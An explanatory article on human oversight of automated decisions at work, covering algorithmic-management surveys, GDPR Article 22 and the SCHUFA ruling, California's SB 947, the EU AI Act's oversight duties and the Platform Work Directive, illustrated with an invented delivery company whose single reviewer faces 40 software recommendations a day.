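# Human oversight of automated decisions at work, and who answers when the overseer does not intervene

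## Automated decisions at work and the people assigned to oversee them

Human oversight of automated decisions at work means assigning a person to approve, monitor or review what a computer system decides. Employers use such systems to draw up rosters, score performance, recommend dismissals and run machinery. The job of the assigned person, the overseer, is to notice and correct the system's mistakes.

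Legislators have begun to require human oversight of automated decisions at work. California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, in 2026. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*, it bars employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline a worker, and it requires human oversight where software assists in the decision. Members of the European Parliament voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to recommend that a human always make decisions on hiring, dismissal, pay changes and discipline, as ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems* reported. Such rules raise the question of who answers when the human overseer lets a wrong decision through.

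### Two settings

In the first setting, a manager reviews what software has concluded about workers. This is part of a wider practice called algorithmic management. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, defines it in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) as the use of software, with or without artificial intelligence, to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally carried out. The definition covers a supermarket's rostering program as well as a system that ranks call-centre staff and marks the lowest for a warning. In a pending lawsuit, current and former Meta employees allege that the company used internal AI systems, keystroke data and algorithmic performance rankings to select people for layoffs, ITPro reports.

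In the second setting, an operator supervises a machine or process that runs by itself. The operator might be a technician in the control room of a chemical plant or the person behind the wheel of an automated test vehicle. The operator watches a stream of readings instead of reading a file, and may have only seconds to react. The harm is usually physical and can fall on a passer-by or the operator as well as a colleague. If the operator does nothing, the machine carries on, whereas a recommendation to dismiss someone can often wait until a manager approves it.

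Both kinds of overseer judge outputs they did not produce, often without seeing how the system arrived at them. Both also tend to work with systems that are right most of the time, which makes it tempting to follow the system even when other evidence contradicts it (a tendency known as automation bias).

A worker who oversees one automated system can also be managed by another. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, found in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) that algorithmic management is most prevalent among clerical workers, technicians, and plant and machine operators. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports high rates of automatically allocated hours, tasks and instructions among locomotive drivers, although its sample included only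 49 of them. A train driver may therefore watch over an automated machine during a shift that another automated system assigned.

### The four parties

Any such case involves four parties. The affected worker is the person the system makes a decision about, such as an employee it recommends dismissing. (If the system is a machine, the person it may injure is in a similar position.) The overseer approves, monitors or reviews what the system does. The employer (the "deployer" in EU AI law) is the organisation that uses the system, and the supplier (the "provider") is the organisation that makes or sells it.

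The supplier, the employer, the overseer and the affected worker can each help prevent errors in a different way. The supplier chooses which data the system uses and how it presents results. The employer decides whether to buy the system, what to use it for, how many overseers to appoint and how much time to give them. The overseer decides individual cases within those limits. The affected worker often knows the fact that would settle the case, but may have no chance to state it before the decision takes effect.

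An employer can also be the supplier if it builds its own software, as the filing against Meta alleges the company did. Even when the two are separate companies, their decisions can be hard to tell apart. An opinion article in Social Europe points out that software an employer buys from a vendor can contain choices about pay, working time and disciplinary rules that employers and unions used to negotiate. Its author wants employers to remain responsible for such software and vendors to remain accountable for flaws in it.

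### Three ways of answering for an outcome

To say that someone "answers for" a wrong decision can mean three different things.

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and answer for it to someone entitled to ask. Suppose scheduling software gives a warehouse worker six night shifts in a row. Her shift manager owes her an explanation, even if he neither chose the software nor saw the roster before it went out.

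Moral responsibility here means deserving blame. For example, a supervisor who knows that software has wrongly flagged a colleague for theft, but approves her dismissal anyway because he dislikes her, deserves blame whether or not anyone finds out.

Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or be punished, and someone can be liable without deserving blame. Under many workers' compensation schemes, for example, the employer or its insurer must pay an employee injured by a machine even if nobody was careless.

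Accountability, blame and legal liability can fall on different parties in the same case. A manager may have to explain a dismissal, the company may have to pay compensation for it, and most of the blame may belong to an executive who ignored warnings about the software. An argument that the overseer is accountable therefore does not show that the overseer is to blame, or that a court should make the overseer pay.

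In the survey behind the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 28% of managers whose firms use algorithmic management reported unclear accountability for wrong decisions. This was the most common concern, narrowly ahead of being unable to follow the logic of the system's decisions (27%) and inadequate protection of workers' health (27%). Many managers were also satisfied with the tools, and 60% said their own decisions had improved. Nearly 90% reported that their firm had at least one measure to govern the tools, most often guidelines. The OECD notes that more research is needed on whether such measures work.

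### How common algorithmic management is

Recent surveys give very different figures, mainly because they counted different things. The OECD asked managers about their firms. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked workers about their own jobs, as did Eurofound. The Commission's latest Eurobarometer poll surveyed companies. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* summarised its results in October 2026.

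| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries | The firm has at least one of 15 tools to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers | United States 90%; France, Germany, Italy and Spain 79% on average; Japan 40% |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | 70,316 people in all 27 EU states, 2024–25 | An automatic system performs a management task with little or no human input | Allocates working time 24%; allocates tasks 21%; ranks workers 12%; can cancel shifts over low ratings 7% |
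| Eurofound | Employees in the EU, 2024 | A computer program performs the task | Monitors performance 19%; allocates tasks 18%; sets working hours 10% |
| Eurobarometer, in The Brussels Times | Small, medium-sized and mid-cap EU companies | The company uses AI or algorithmic management | 42% |

The OECD's figures are the highest because its test is the easiest to meet. A firm counts if it has a single program that records working time, and the OECD itself attributes the high totals to this broad definition. Its breakdown by tool is more useful for studying discipline. Across the six countries, the adoption rate was 14% for tools that sanction poor performance and 23% for tools that reward good performance. Adoption was unusually high in the United States, where more than three-quarters of the managers said their firms provide ten or more of the 15 tools.

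Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues object to such broad totals. They argue that a single definition groups companies that merely collect data on working time with companies that combine intrusive surveillance with automated direction and evaluation. They therefore counted digital monitoring separately. By their count, employers digitally monitor the working hours of 37% of EU workers, well above the share for any form of algorithmic management, and only about 2% of workers experience every form of monitoring and algorithmic management.

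Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) uses a different threshold. It includes workers who said that a program does the task to a large extent or to some extent, so a program that shares the work with a manager also counts. The interviews date from 2024, although the full report on algorithmic management appeared only in October 2026, so the present level may well be higher.

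The Eurobarometer figure needs the most care because it covers AI as well as algorithmic management. Customer service was the most common application among users, at 47%, compared with 36% for performance monitoring and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. If these are shares of the companies that use the tools, as The Brussels Times reports, about 15% of all the companies surveyed monitor performance this way. Most users described their use as limited and experimental.

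According to dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026), the same poll's definition of algorithmic management includes tools that only make recommendations and leave the final decision to people. Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru* reports that 90% of companies said people take the decisions, and only 2% use fully automated systems. (The Brussels Times reports the 2% as a share of decisions, so the unit is uncertain.) Either way, software that advises a person is far more common in these companies than software that decides alone. The answers do not show how closely those people check the advice. Nearly half of the companies (49%) said they do not trust AI or automated systems for decisions about staff.

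Some other figures in the press are easy to confuse with these. ITPro cites an estimate, which it attributes to EU research, that algorithmic management reaches 42% of EU workers. This is unrelated to the Eurobarometer's figure of 42% of companies. *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025) reported the share in its title and also cited the OECD's figure of roughly eight in ten European companies. Both can be true, because a company may own a tool that makes no decisions about anyone.

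The task lists used by the OECD, Eurofound and the Joint Research Centre have no separate entry for dismissal. The nearest entries are the OECD's tools to sanction poor performance and the Joint Research Centre's automatic cancellation of shifts. The surveys therefore cannot show how often software recommends dismissal, though they do show that it helps manage at least a large minority of European workers.

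Many Europeans evidently accept the use of software in decisions at work as long as a person is also involved. RTÉ's *EU poll shows strong support for AI protections at work* covered a poll of 26,400 people across the EU. A majority supported the use of robots and AI to make decisions at work, according to the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), but 74% also supported a ban on fully automated decisions in the workplace, according to Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025).

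### A delivery company with one reviewer

The company in the following example and all of its numbers are invented. The example is set in transport and storage, a realistic choice because Eurofound lists it among the three sectors where algorithmic management is most prevalent.

A delivery company buys software to look for fraud by its drivers, such as marking a parcel as delivered and keeping it. Every working day the software recommends disciplining or dismissing 40 drivers. The drivers are employees who do not get their work through a digital labour platform, so they fall outside the EU's Platform Work Directive, whose safeguards Social Europe describes as confined to platform work. The company assigns one reviewer to the recommendations, and no penalty takes effect until she approves it.

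The reviewer has 40 cases to check in an eight-hour day, which leaves 12 minutes for each. A proper check takes 45 minutes, because she has to compare the delivery scans with the van's location records, read the customer's complaint and consider the driver's account. Forty proper checks would take 30 hours, so the company, which employs one reviewer, would need four to finish them in a day.

Four of the 40 recommendations are wrong because those drivers committed no fraud. The reviewer does not know how many are wrong or which ones. She could pick ten files at random and check them properly, which would take 450 minutes and leave one minute for each of the remaining 30. On average she would find one of the four mistakes, and on about three days in ten she would find none. If she approves everything instead, she will be right in 36 of the 40 cases, and nothing about her day will look unusual.

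The supplier built software that is wrong one time in ten. The employer bought it and decided that one person was enough to review its recommendations. The reviewer could reject any of them, and the four drivers had no say in any of this. If she approves all 40, it is unclear who is responsible for the four that are wrong.

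## When a decision counts as the machine's own

No one can answer for the four wrong penalties at the delivery company until it is clear whether the reviewer or the software made those decisions. Most legal duties depend on this distinction, and laws differ on when a decision counts as the software's.

A decision is solely automated if the system's output takes effect without anyone considering the case. An employer primarily relies on a system if a person makes the decision but bases it mainly on the output. A system merely assists if its output is one piece of evidence among several, and the person could have reached the same result without it.

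*SB 947* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill for California's Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, recounts a case of sole automation. A worker named Diallo lost his job because his former manager, who had been laid off, had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. The system blocked his entry pass, then his log-ins, and he was escorted from the building. His manager at the time could do nothing, and the company took three weeks to find the cause. If the system had prompted that manager to confirm the termination, and he had clicked "yes" because the screen showed an expired contract, the company would have relied primarily on the system. If he had instead treated the expiry as a reason to call the personnel department and read the contract, the system would only have assisted him.

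A rule that covers only fully automated decisions would miss most managers who use AI to make decisions about workers. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers. Of those, 20% let it make final decisions without human input. By these figures, which are rough at best, a ban on fully automated decisions would affect about 12% of the managers surveyed.

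### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal has legal effects because it ends a contract. A formal warning may be similarly significant if it puts the job at risk, but a small change to a roster probably is not.

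In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (the CJEU) read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* An employer can therefore break the rule even if no worker objects, although it is worded as a "right".

Article 22(2) contains three exceptions that allow an organisation to let software decide alone. They apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, is authorised by EU or national law that sets suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Employers will struggle to use the contract exception for dismissals, because a manager could usually make the same decision, so automating it is rarely necessary. Consent must be free, and data protection authorities doubt that employees can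 freely refuse their employer. That leaves authorisation by law, which varies between member states.

Under Article 22(3), an employer that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the worker obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) allows these decisions to use sensitive data, such as health records or trade union membership, only if the employer has explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards are in place.

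Article 22 does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. A simple rule that ends a worker's access on a certain date is automated processing just as much as a machine-learning model is. (The EU AI Act is a separate law that requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems even when a person takes the final decision.)

An employer could place a person at the end of an automated process and argue that Article 22 no longer applied because the decision was not "solely" automated. Cloisters, a barristers' chambers, notes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that this qualification had long caused concern. The SCHUFA ruling partly closed the loophole.

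### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay. A lender refused credit to a consumer, called OQ in the court papers, based on his score. He asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data about him, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. SCHUFA argued that it had decided nothing, because the lender made its own choice. The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

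The CJEU split Article 22(1) into three conditions: a decision, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The calculation was automated because it was a form of profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict something about a person. On the effects, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost every case. It concluded that producing the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract.

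The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had not decided, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, not just the lender, must now comply with Article 22.

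At work, then, a dismissal signed by a person can still count as the machine's own decision. If a company scores drivers for other companies, and those companies nearly always dismiss the drivers with the lowest scores, the scoring company's position closely resembles SCHUFA's. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that Hamburg's data protection authority extended this reasoning to AI in general, because organisations often use AI systems to prepare decisions that others then take.

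In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU did not say how often or how closely a third party has to follow a score before that party "draws strongly" on it. The case also involved two separate organisations, whereas an employer that runs scoring software itself has no third party. The concern about gaps in protection seems to apply there too, but a court would have to extend the ruling. The ruling also did not settle the outcome for SCHUFA, since the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law supplied a valid exception, as Michalsons notes.

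The European Commission has since proposed changing Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The November 2025 text would have turned the prohibition into a list of permitted cases and allowed the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

By late November 2026 none of this had become law. The digital rights network EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise text circulating among member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The governments agreed a negotiating position on 21 October, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Summaries by the Society for Computers & Law, in *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, and by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), mention no change to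 Article 22. This is consistent with EDRi's finding but does not prove that the article is unchanged. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position. Reports that the "omnibus" has passed usually refer to the part on AI, which the Society for Computers & Law says was adopted on 29 June 2026.

### What California's SB 947 requires

California's main test is whether a decision relies primarily on an automated system. SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds a part on "automated decision systems" to the state's Labor Code and applies from 1 July 2027. The legislative tracking site GovBuddy reproduces the enacted text in *SB 947* (2026).

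The bill defines an automated decision system as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. The system must issue a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. Databases, calculators and spam filters do not count. The committee staff presented Diallo's dismissal as the kind of event the bill addressed, but a program that only acts on an expiry date may fall outside this definition.

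The law covers public and private employers but protects only their employees. The drafts that legislative committees analysed in April and June also protected independent contractors. The law's rules on human review apply only to discipline and termination, not to hiring, pay or scheduling. Article 22 can cover all of these decisions if the effect on the person is serious enough.

SB 947 bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or terminate an employee. An employer that relies primarily on a system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, supervisors' evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the output for the decision if it cannot corroborate it, or if the reviewer concludes that the output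 is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

Under SB 947 as enacted, an employer that can show the software merely assisted has no duty to corroborate. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, described it more broadly in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), saying it required human oversight whenever employers use such systems "to assist" in these decisions. ITPro described the law in similar terms.

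An employer that relied primarily on a system to make a decision must also give the employee a separate, plain-language written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must disclose that reliance, confirm that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, name a contact person and explain that retaliation is illegal. The employee can then request a "meaningful, objective description" of their data that the system used.

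In a case about sole reliance or missing corroboration, the party bringing the case must first show that the employer used an automated system to make the decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the rules on review and notice. This helps the enforcing authority considerably, because the employer holds the records of what its reviewer looked at.

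The Labor Commissioner, who heads the state's labour standards enforcement, can investigate, order temporary relief, issue citations and sue. Public prosecutors can sue too. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500, and the Commissioner or prosecutors can also ask a court for injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees. McNerney's announcement confirms that the bill creates no private right of action, so employees cannot sue under it for their own losses.

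Employees may be able to enforce SB 947 indirectly through California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), which lets them sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf when an employer breaks the Labor Code. A National Law Review analysis for employers predicts attempts to do this, and a worker-side article in the same publication treats the route as available. SB 947 does not mention PAGA, so the courts will probably have to decide whether it applies.

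A union and an employer can opt out of the law through a collective agreement that waives it in clear and unambiguous terms, sets out wages and working conditions, and provides protection from algorithmic management. The law does not specify how strong that protection must be. The law also exempts systems to the extent that federal law or a binding federal contract requires them for developing aircraft or for national security, military, space or defence products.

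SB 947 is narrower than SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025. SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers and job applicants before using these systems, and would have restricted the use of customer ratings. Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered even harmless tools, HR Dive reported. He also wanted to see first how well forthcoming state privacy regulations worked. The new bill dropped the advance notices and the rules on applicants. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), the bill also dropped the limit on customer ratings in direct response to the veto.

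### Weak points in the California law

SB 947 does not define "primarily relies", and at least three readings are plausible. A court could compare the weight the employer gave the output with the weight it gave everything else. It could ask whether the employer would have made the same decision without the output. Or it could find primary reliance wherever the case began with software flagging an employee whom nobody had suspected.

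These readings can give opposite answers. Suppose software flags a driver for theft, and a manager spends two days interviewing witnesses before dismissing him. On the first reading, the company did not primarily rely on the software, because the manager gave most weight to the interviews. On the second, it did, because there would have been no investigation without the flag. If the first reading prevails, an employer that investigates thoroughly has no duty to give notice, and the driver may never learn that software flagged him.

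The notice has a related flaw because the employer initially decides whether it owes one. An employer that considers its software a mere aid will send nothing. The employee then has little reason to suspect that a system was involved, yet the burden of proof shifts only after someone establishes that one was. The burden rule will therefore work best where the Labor Commissioner is already investigating, or where a colleague has revealed how the company uses its software.

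The rule also appears to contain a drafting error. It applies once someone shows that the employer used a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the law refers to termination. "Deactivation" usually means cutting off a gig worker's account, and the earlier drafts used the word throughout. An employer could therefore argue that the burden does not shift in an ordinary dismissal, though this argument seems weak because the same sentence also mentions termination.

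Corroboration is a more serious problem, because the reviewer may check the output against the same data that produced it. This matters less when the data are accurate and the software misread them. The Assembly committee describes a company whose van camera system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. The footage was presumably accurate, so a reviewer who watched it could have caught the software's mistake.

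Errors caused by faulty data are different, because the reviewer can't find them by checking recommendations against the same data. Suppose all four of the delivery company's wrong recommendations come from scanners that logged parcels as delivered while they were still in the van. All 40 recommendations will match the scan log, so if the reviewer checks them against it, she will confirm them all, and 36 (90%) will be right, the same as before her review. If she uses the van's location records instead and they expose three of the four errors, she will confirm 37 recommendations, of which 36 (about 97%) are right.

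The June draft of SB 947 was stricter, requiring a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" whenever an employer primarily relied on an output. The final text requires corroboration instead, which can come from either the system's own data or other evidence. A careful employer will look for other evidence, but SB 947 does not require it to.

### The delivery company under both laws

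If the company and its drivers are in the EU, or in California after July 2027, the results depend mostly on what the reviewer does with the 40 recommendations.

| What happens to the 40 recommendations | GDPR Article 22 | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| They take effect without review | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Prohibited |
| The reviewer approves them all unread | Probably still solely automated | Unlawful, because nobody corroborated them |
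| She compares each one with the software's own data | Uncertain; depends on how strongly the company follows the output | Probably lawful, if the company sends the notices |
| Four reviewers check each one against independent records | Probably outside Article 22 | Lawful; the company may even deny primary reliance |

Under the GDPR, the company would point out that no penalty takes effect until the reviewer approves it. This defence is weak if she approves everything unread, because her approval then adds nothing to the software's output. If she opens the files but almost always follows the software, the drivers could cite SCHUFA and argue that the recommendation was already the decision. Because the company runs the software itself, the drivers would be asking a court to extend the ruling to a single organisation. If they succeeded, the company would need one of the exceptions in Article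 22(2), and neither the contract nor consent is likely to help it. Breaches of Article 22 can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In California, the company almost certainly relies primarily on the software, at least for the 30 cases a day that its reviewer can give only a minute each. SB 947 sets no minimum review time, so the company could claim that a glance at the scan log corroborates the recommendation. But it would have to prove this, and a prosecutor could question whether a minute is long enough to corroborate anything.

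If the authorities counted each of those 30 decisions as one violation, the penalties would total $15,000 a day. Proper checks would require three more reviewers, who would cost $840 a day at a hypothetical wage of $35 an hour. Counting only penalties, breaking the law would be cheaper if the authorities penalised fewer than about one violation in 18. Punitive damages and legal fees could change that calculation, but deterrence depends far more on how often the state enforces the law than on the $500 penalty.

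### Objections from employers and from workers

A coalition of employer associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. In April it complained mainly that the bill would require a full investigation whenever software "assists", whether the software informed 1% of a decision or 99%. The coalition also objected to allowing private lawsuits, covering independent contractors, and requiring disclosure of raw data, corroborating evidence and the name of the software's supplier. It warned that a ban on predicting workers' behaviour would hamper banks that use predictive tools to detect fraud.

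The legislature at least partly met all these objections. The final text requires review only when an employer relies primarily on the system, creates no private right of action, protects only employees, and requires only a description of the employee's data. It drops the general ban on predicting behaviour but still bars employers from using a system to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights. Uber and Lyft had argued that the bill would conflict with separate California rules on deactivating drivers, but that objection lost most of its force when the legislature removed independent contractors from the bill.

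Other business objections still apply. The coalition argued that compliance would be costly, that small mistakes would lead to litigation, and that employers would avoid tools that might reduce bias. Compliance does cost money, as the delivery company's three extra reviewers show, but much of that money goes to finding out whether an accusation is true. The claim about bias is harder to assess. SB 947 lets employers keep their tools, and a reviewer could catch a biased output as well as a mistaken one.

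Opponents also doubted that the state needed another law. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions were only finalised in September 2025, and the Senate committee's staff asked which gaps in them the bill would fill. Cities and counties added that nobody had given them examples of misuse by local government. They also feared that the opt-out clause would draw essential hospital systems into collective bargaining, because an agreement must provide protection from "algorithmic management", which SB 947 does not define.

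Worker advocates consider the remedies too weak. The worker-side article in the National Law Review calls the law an important first step but criticizes it for not letting employees recover lost wages or compensation for emotional distress. PAGA suits would not cover these losses either. If the company wrongly dismissed a driver, it could pay a $500 penalty and he would still have no claim under SB 947 for the months he spent out of work. He would need another legal ground, such as discrimination or breach of contract.

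The same article compares SB 947 with a bill in the US Congress, the No Robot Bosses Act. That bill would let individuals sue for their actual losses or for statutory damages of up to $20,000 per violation, or up to $40,000 if the violation is wilful or repeated. It has limited support and is unlikely to advance.

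## Approving, monitoring and reviewing afterwards

How California's SB 947 and Article 22 of the GDPR apply depends on how much a person contributed to a decision. An employer must also decide when that person gets involved. The overseer can approve a decision before it takes effect, watch the system and stop it if necessary, or re-examine the decision later. These arrangements are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the overseer does nothing.

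A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect, so inaction blocks it. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it, but a decision goes through if that person does nothing. In a review on request, a person re-examines a decision when the affected worker asks. By then the decision has taken effect, and the worker may already have lost pay or a job.

### A week without the reviewer

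The delivery company's software recommends penalties for 40 drivers every working day, four of whom have done nothing wrong. Suppose the company's only reviewer is ill for a five-day week and nobody replaces her.

| Arrangement | What happens to the week's 200 recommendations | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | All 200 wait for her return | The company, which cannot act on the 180 that are correct |
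| Human on the loop | All 200 penalties take effect, 20 of them wrongly | The 20 innocent drivers |
| Review on request | All 200 penalties take effect, 20 of them wrongly, and complaints go unanswered | The 20 innocent drivers, permanently if they never complain |

Requiring her approval protects the drivers best while she is away. Once she returns, she can properly check only ten cases a day, so the queue grows by another 150 a week. The delay hurts the company because drivers who steal parcels stay on the road, and the company will be tempted to have her clear the queue by approving files unread. That would remove the advantage of requiring approval. If she checked ten files at random and approved the other 30 unread, about three wrong penalties a day would get through, the same as if she were on the loop and stopped only the mistakes she found in ten random files.

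An employer can also change the type of oversight without changing what it is called. If the software approves every recommendation that has waited 24 hours, the reviewer is on the loop, even if the company handbook still says she approves each case.

Review on request can make good use of her time. If two of the four innocent drivers complain each day, along with eight of the 36 who did commit fraud, she can check all ten complaints properly and correct two mistakes. She would find only one on average by picking ten files at random. These numbers are invented, but innocent drivers do have more reason to complain. However, the two drivers whose cases she corrects have already felt the penalty, and the two who did not complain, perhaps because they did not know that software was involved, never get a correction.

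Machine operators are usually on the loop, because a process that paused for approval at every step could hardly run. Some designers reverse the default for emergencies. Many trains, for example, brake automatically if the driver stops responding to a signal. But blocking an action is safe only if the situation is already safe. If a control system needs permission to cool an overheating tank, the tank will keep overheating if the operator does nothing.

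Some researchers doubt that approval counts as oversight. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, adopt a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in which a human in the loop is part of the process, which produces no output without that person. A human on the loop stands outside the process and can prevent, change or override its output. On this view, only the person on the loop performs oversight in the full sense, and a person who routinely approves everything provides none.

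The argument is right about routine approval, as the 30 unread files show, but the rest of it is less convincing for decisions about workers. A reviewer who reads each file and rejects the bad ones is correcting the software in any ordinary sense, and the drivers are better off if a dismissal needs her approval than if it goes ahead unless she objects.

In a more distant form of control, which lawyers call human in command, managers decide whether to use the system and review its overall performance, but do not intervene in individual decisions. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from the legal commentary In Principle, gives the example of software that decides on salary increases. At the delivery company, a director who studied a year of overturned dismissals might switch the software off, but that would be too late to protect the drivers already wrongly dismissed.

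### What the EU AI Act asks of suppliers and employers

The EU AI Act leaves the choice between these arrangements largely open. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to hire workers, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and monitor and evaluate performance. The delivery company's fraud software would probably qualify if it meets the Act's definition of AI, but Social Europe points out that some algorithmic management tools do not.

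Article 14 mainly concerns the supplier. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper that reproduces the article, oversight has to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

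- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The supplier can build these safeguards into the product, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. For the delivery software, this might mean telling reviewers that it wrongly accuses one driver in ten, showing which scans led to an accusation, and making rejection as easy as approval. The Act does not go into that much detail. It also does not require the reviewer to see every case before a penalty takes effect, so a system with a human on the loop can comply.

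Article 26 requires the employer to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk, it must suspend its use and alert the supplier and the authorities. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them. Before it uses a high-risk system at work, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

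Neither article specifies how many cases one person may handle. The delivery company could argue that it has complied with Article 26 because its reviewer is trained and can reject any recommendation. The drivers could reply that someone with 12 minutes for a 45-minute check lacks the necessary "support". The drivers' reading fits Article 14 better, since it requires effective oversight. But Article 26 also leaves employers free to organise their own resources, and courts will have to decide how far that freedom goes.

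The answer may depend on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. An inspector using a checklist would record that the delivery company has a trained reviewer and a working "reject" button. To find out whether she catches mistakes, the inspector would have to slip cases with known errors into her queue.

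### The duties now start in December 2027

None of this binds employers yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start of the AI Act's duties for employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Delays in writing technical standards helped drive the extension, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The transitional rule may matter more than the new date. According to Orrick, systems that suppliers place on the EU market before 2 December 2027 fall under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. If the delivery company bought its software in 2026 and the supplier never substantially modified it, the company might never owe its drivers oversight under Article 26. Suppliers often update software, so disputes will probably be about which updates count as substantial. Systems intended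 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

Workers who supervise machines face a different timetable, because the duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The amendments also moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to another part of the Act's annex, so fewer of the Act's duties apply to machinery. An operator of an automated press will therefore depend more on machinery law than on Articles 14 and 26.

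### What platforms must leave to people

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, goes further than the AI Act for people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. It lists human oversight among its purposes. Its rules on algorithmic management, unlike SB 947, protect self-employed couriers as well as employees. They also combine approval, monitoring and review afterwards.

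Article 10 requires a person to decide whether to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or to take any other step that harms the worker as much. Human Rights Watch (2026) calls this a ban on firing by algorithm. Software can still recommend a suspension, though, so the person who signs it may simply follow the recommendation.

For other decisions, such as who gets the next delivery, the system can act alone while the platform oversees it. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how decisions made or supported by its systems affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment. Workers' representatives take part in the evaluation and receive the results, which workers can also ask to see. If the platform discovers a high risk of discrimination or finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent such decisions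 in future, which can mean changing the system or abandoning it.

EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety and health at work, notes that platforms should provide enough staff for oversight. A National Law Review comparison with the AI Act stresses that overseers need competence, training and authority, including the authority to override automated decisions. "Enough" is undefined here too, but worker representatives who take part in the evaluation can at least ask how many cases each overseer handles.

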